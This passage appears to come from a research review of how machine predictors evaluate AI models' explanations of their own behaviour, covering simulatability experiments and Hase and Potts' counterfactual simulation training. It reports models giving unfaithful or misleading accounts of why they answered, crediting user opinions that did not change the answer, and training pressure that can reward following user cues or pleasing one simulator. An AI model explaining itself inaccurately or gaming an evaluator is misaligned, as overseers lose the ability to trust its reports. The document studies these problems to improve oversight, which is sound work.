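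If 70% of the answers stayed the same, the predictor's hit rate would have fallen from about 72% to 68%, but its sensitivity (d′) would still have risen from 0.97 to 1.39. Sensitivity would have fallen only if more than about four-fifths of the answers stayed the same. The explanations therefore probably informed this predictor, but publishing the hit rates would show whether they did.

Mayne and colleagues also counted an explanation as "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after seeing it. The share was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and about 6% to 9% for the newest commercial models. They counted an explanation even if every predictor was already wrong before seeing it, so some of these items may just have been hard. The share of items on which most predictors switched from right to wrong would better measure how often explanations mislead.

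### Explanations borrowed from another model

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, perhaps by pointing out relevant details or making the original answer seem certain. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer to the same question. This applies the mismatched explanation described earlier on a large scale. They used the top three models in each family and left out predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

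| Family of the model being predicted | Normalised gain, own explanations | Normalised gain, borrowed explanations | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanations did better in every family, and the advantage is statistically significant each time. The last column matters more for the dispute about persuasion, because it shows that roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model describing a different system's decision.

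We can't attribute all of that to persuasion, because an explanation borrowed from another model can be true of both. Two banks that refuse loans to anyone whose repayments exceed a third of their income could swap explanations without misleading anybody. Language models learn from much the same text and probably give similar weight to chest pain or blood pressure, so one model's reasons for diagnosing heart disease may well apply to another.

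The comparison is most informative where the two explanations lead to different predictions. Mayne and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both expected an employee to leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers about an employee who had been there longer and was better educated. All five predictors were right when they read the explanation from the model they were predicting, and wrong when they read the other model's. Repeating the whole analysis on cases like this would show how much the predictions depend on the explanation being true of the model.

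The paper concludes that models have "privileged" knowledge of themselves, meaning knowledge that an outside observer can't get. The control doesn't quite show this, because the models that wrote the borrowed explanations had never studied the model being predicted. *Would this change your answer?* describes a stricter test, in which two models were trained on the same records of how one of them behaves. That model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did. This test involved predictions rather than explanations, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the second weakens the case for privileged knowledge.

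Neither table shows how people would respond. The predictors may fill the gaps in an explanation much as the explained model would, because they learned from similar text. But a person who reads that a patient's symptoms are "atypical" may not know which other symptoms the model would treat the same way.

### Explanations of surprising behaviour

*Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, reported a less encouraging result with a different kind of test item. An AI investigator read thousands of a model's responses, picked out unexpected behaviour and looked for its cause by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B described a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

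A predictor reads the original conversation and judges whether a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. In the filtered test set, half of the edits had changed the rate by 50 points or more, and half by 15 points or less. The edits that had little or no effect are plausible too, since the investigator chose to try them.

Five predictors, from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, did no better when they also read an explanation from the model that had behaved oddly. The researchers then trained two Qwen models to report the causes the investigator had found. These models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones.

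Explanations can lower a strong predictor's accuracy even if it is no more gullible than a weak one. Suppose the explanations point to the correct prediction on 65% of items, and every predictor follows them. A predictor that would have scored 58% alone gains 7 points, while one that would have scored 75% loses 10. These figures are invented, but we would expect this pattern if predictors trusted confident explanations too much.

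Other results in the paper suggest that the smaller trained model had learned what a good explanation sounds like. In one test, users described a personal conflict and gave their own opinion of who was at fault. The researchers then asked the model why it had answered as it did. After training, the smaller Qwen model attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed the answer, but also in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. The larger model distinguished between these cases better, at 61% and 31%. Claude Opus 4.8, which explained the same answers as an outside observer, cited the user's opinion every time.

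### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies included Qwen3 8B. Its explanations produced a normalised gain of 29% in Mayne and colleagues' test, but in *Would this change your answer?* they gave no benefit. *Would this change your answer?* switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which Mayne and colleagues apparently left on. However, the Gemma models in Mayne and colleagues' study had no such reasoning, and their explanations still helped.

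The tasks differ much more. A patient record lists a few features, and at most two of them change from the original case to the new one. An explanation that names the important features is therefore likely to cover the change. In an open-ended conversation, almost any phrase could be the cause of the model's answer.

The second study also selected behaviour that was hard to foresee. If Gemma had known that the names "max" and "min" were misleading it, it would probably not have made the mistake, so we can't expect it to cite them as the cause. But when a model diagnoses heart disease, the textbook reasons are often close to the real ones, which also fits the finding that borrowed explanations worked almost as well as the model's own.

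The predictors also started with different information. Mayne and colleagues showed them only the model's answer, whereas in the second study they read its full response, which may already have contained much of the information in the explanation. Some of the second study's predictors were also stronger, and the first study suggests that stronger predictors gain less from explanations.

The most important difference seems to be the selection of surprising behaviour. Researchers could check this by repeating the first study on cases where a model disagrees with most of the others. If the model's explanations still help in those cases, they must contain more than common medical or financial knowledge.

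### Text that shifts a machine predictor without informing it

Another experiment in *Would this change your answer?* gives the clearest sign that machine predictors are open to something like persuasion. It tested a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted, with and without these descriptions, how edits would affect Gemma 3 27B.

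The descriptions made Claude more likely to predict that an edit wouldn't matter, but no better at distinguishing the edits that mattered from those that didn't. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the others. By the signal detection formulas given earlier, its sensitivity barely changed (from 1.26 to 1.21), while its criterion for predicting a change rose from about 0 to 0.27.

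The same tool affected other predictors differently. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.5's score went from 0.82 to 0.81, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.79 to 0.65. A team that used only one of these models as its predictor would have concluded that the descriptions were useless (GPT-5.5) or harmful (Gemini).

### Training a model to be predictable

If a machine can score explanations cheaply, developers can also train models to raise the score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Their procedure has five steps:

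1. They make pairs of questions. In the main experiments, one question contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the two answers, and the other is the same question without it.
2. The model answers both questions and writes out its reasoning.
3. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue and the model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts the answer to the question without the cue. It also makes this prediction without seeing the reasoning.
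4. If the simulator gets it wrong after reading the reasoning, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning until the simulator gets it right, with up to ten attempts.
5. The model trains to produce the reasoning that led to correct predictions and to avoid the reasoning that didn't. Examples count for more if the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction.

They repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds. To succeed, the model has to admit when a cue changed its answer and must not blame the cue when it made no difference. Hase and Potts combine the two in one score:

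score = √(hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

On four datasets, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points. Before training, the simulator detected only 12% of the answers that a cue had changed on a set of logic problems. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement also carried over to new kinds of cue and new datasets.

The gain in accuracy was much smaller, about 2 points, when a language model wrote more varied follow-up questions, as in Chen and colleagues' test. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved even without reading the reasoning, so the model's answers had become easier to predict without its reasoning becoming more informative.

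### Does training suit the simulator?

Training repeatedly puts the model itself under the pressure that Herman described among researchers, with the same simulator as its reader each time. But Hase and Potts score the simulator's predictions against the model's real answers, so a pleasing but false account of a cue's influence will usually receive no reward.

The trained model's reasoning can also be plain enough for anyone to follow. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and suggested that it wasn't. The trained model first argued that eating it was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. Before training, the model had noted the user's opinion and given the same final answer, but it hadn't said that the opinion determined its answer.

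Still, the procedure rewards whatever helps this simulator, which has already had some side effects. Reasoning can earn the extra weight only when the simulator would otherwise have been wrong, which mostly happens when a cue has changed the model's answer. The reward therefore favours following cues as well as admitting to it. Hase and Potts found that too large a weight could make the model follow cues more often, and they chose a value that kept the rate roughly constant.

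The varied questions included only items on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer. This filter is a sensible way to force the simulator to use the reasoning, but it also teaches the model to correct that particular simulator's expectations. People may have different expectations, and may need details that the simulator would have guessed.

The limits of the improvement suggest that the model learned to report certain kinds of influence rather than to explain itself in general. One model's score rose from 34% to 72% on cues that argue for an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues that argue against one, even though its training included such cues. Training on cues also didn't help with the varied questions, and training on the varied questions didn't help with cues.

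Developers who train this way should score the result with people and with simulators from other model families that played no part in the training. They could also have another model reword the reasoning while keeping its content. If the gain then disappears, the simulator was probably responding to particular phrases.

### From machine predictors to people

A gain with a machine predictor shows that the explanation helped at least one reader predict the model on those items, but not how much people would gain. Hong and Roth's human participants improved by only 2 points on questions where their language-model judges improved far more. People may skim an explanation or fail to see what it implies for a new case. The machine's score also doesn't measure how confident people would become.

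When explanations don't improve a language model's predictions, it is just as hard to conclude that they wouldn't help people. The language model may already predict a similar model well without help, so an explanation that teaches it nothing new could still be useful to a person who has never used such a system. But if the predictor fails even with explanations known to be true, the test provides no evidence about the explanations, so the ALMANACS check for this problem is worth copying.

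Rankings may transfer better from language models to people than the size of the gain does. Mills and colleagues found GPT-4's results broadly consistent with those of human evaluators, with some disagreements, and recommend using it alongside people rather than instead of them. Mayne and colleagues' five predictors ranked the 18 models in a fairly similar order, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking therefore depends less on any one predictor, but five language models can share a bias that people don't have.

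Before relying on a machine predictor, researchers should give people and the machine the same sample of items and compare how much the explanations improve their predictions. They should compare separately the items where the explained model is wrong and those where it changes its answer, because two predictors can have the same overall accuracy and still be misled by different explanations. If the improvements match, the machine can stand in for people on similar items with the same kind of explanation. Researchers should repeat the comparison for a new kind of explanation or a model trained to score well with the predictor.

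Machine predictors are also useful for choosing which explanations to test on people, and SimEvals was meant to be used this way. Suppose a team has ten explanation methods but can test only three on people. Choosing the three with the highest machine scores would favour methods that suit machines, and the team would never find out whether it had discarded one that people understand better. Testing the top two and one chosen at random from the other eight would give the team some chance of finding such a method.
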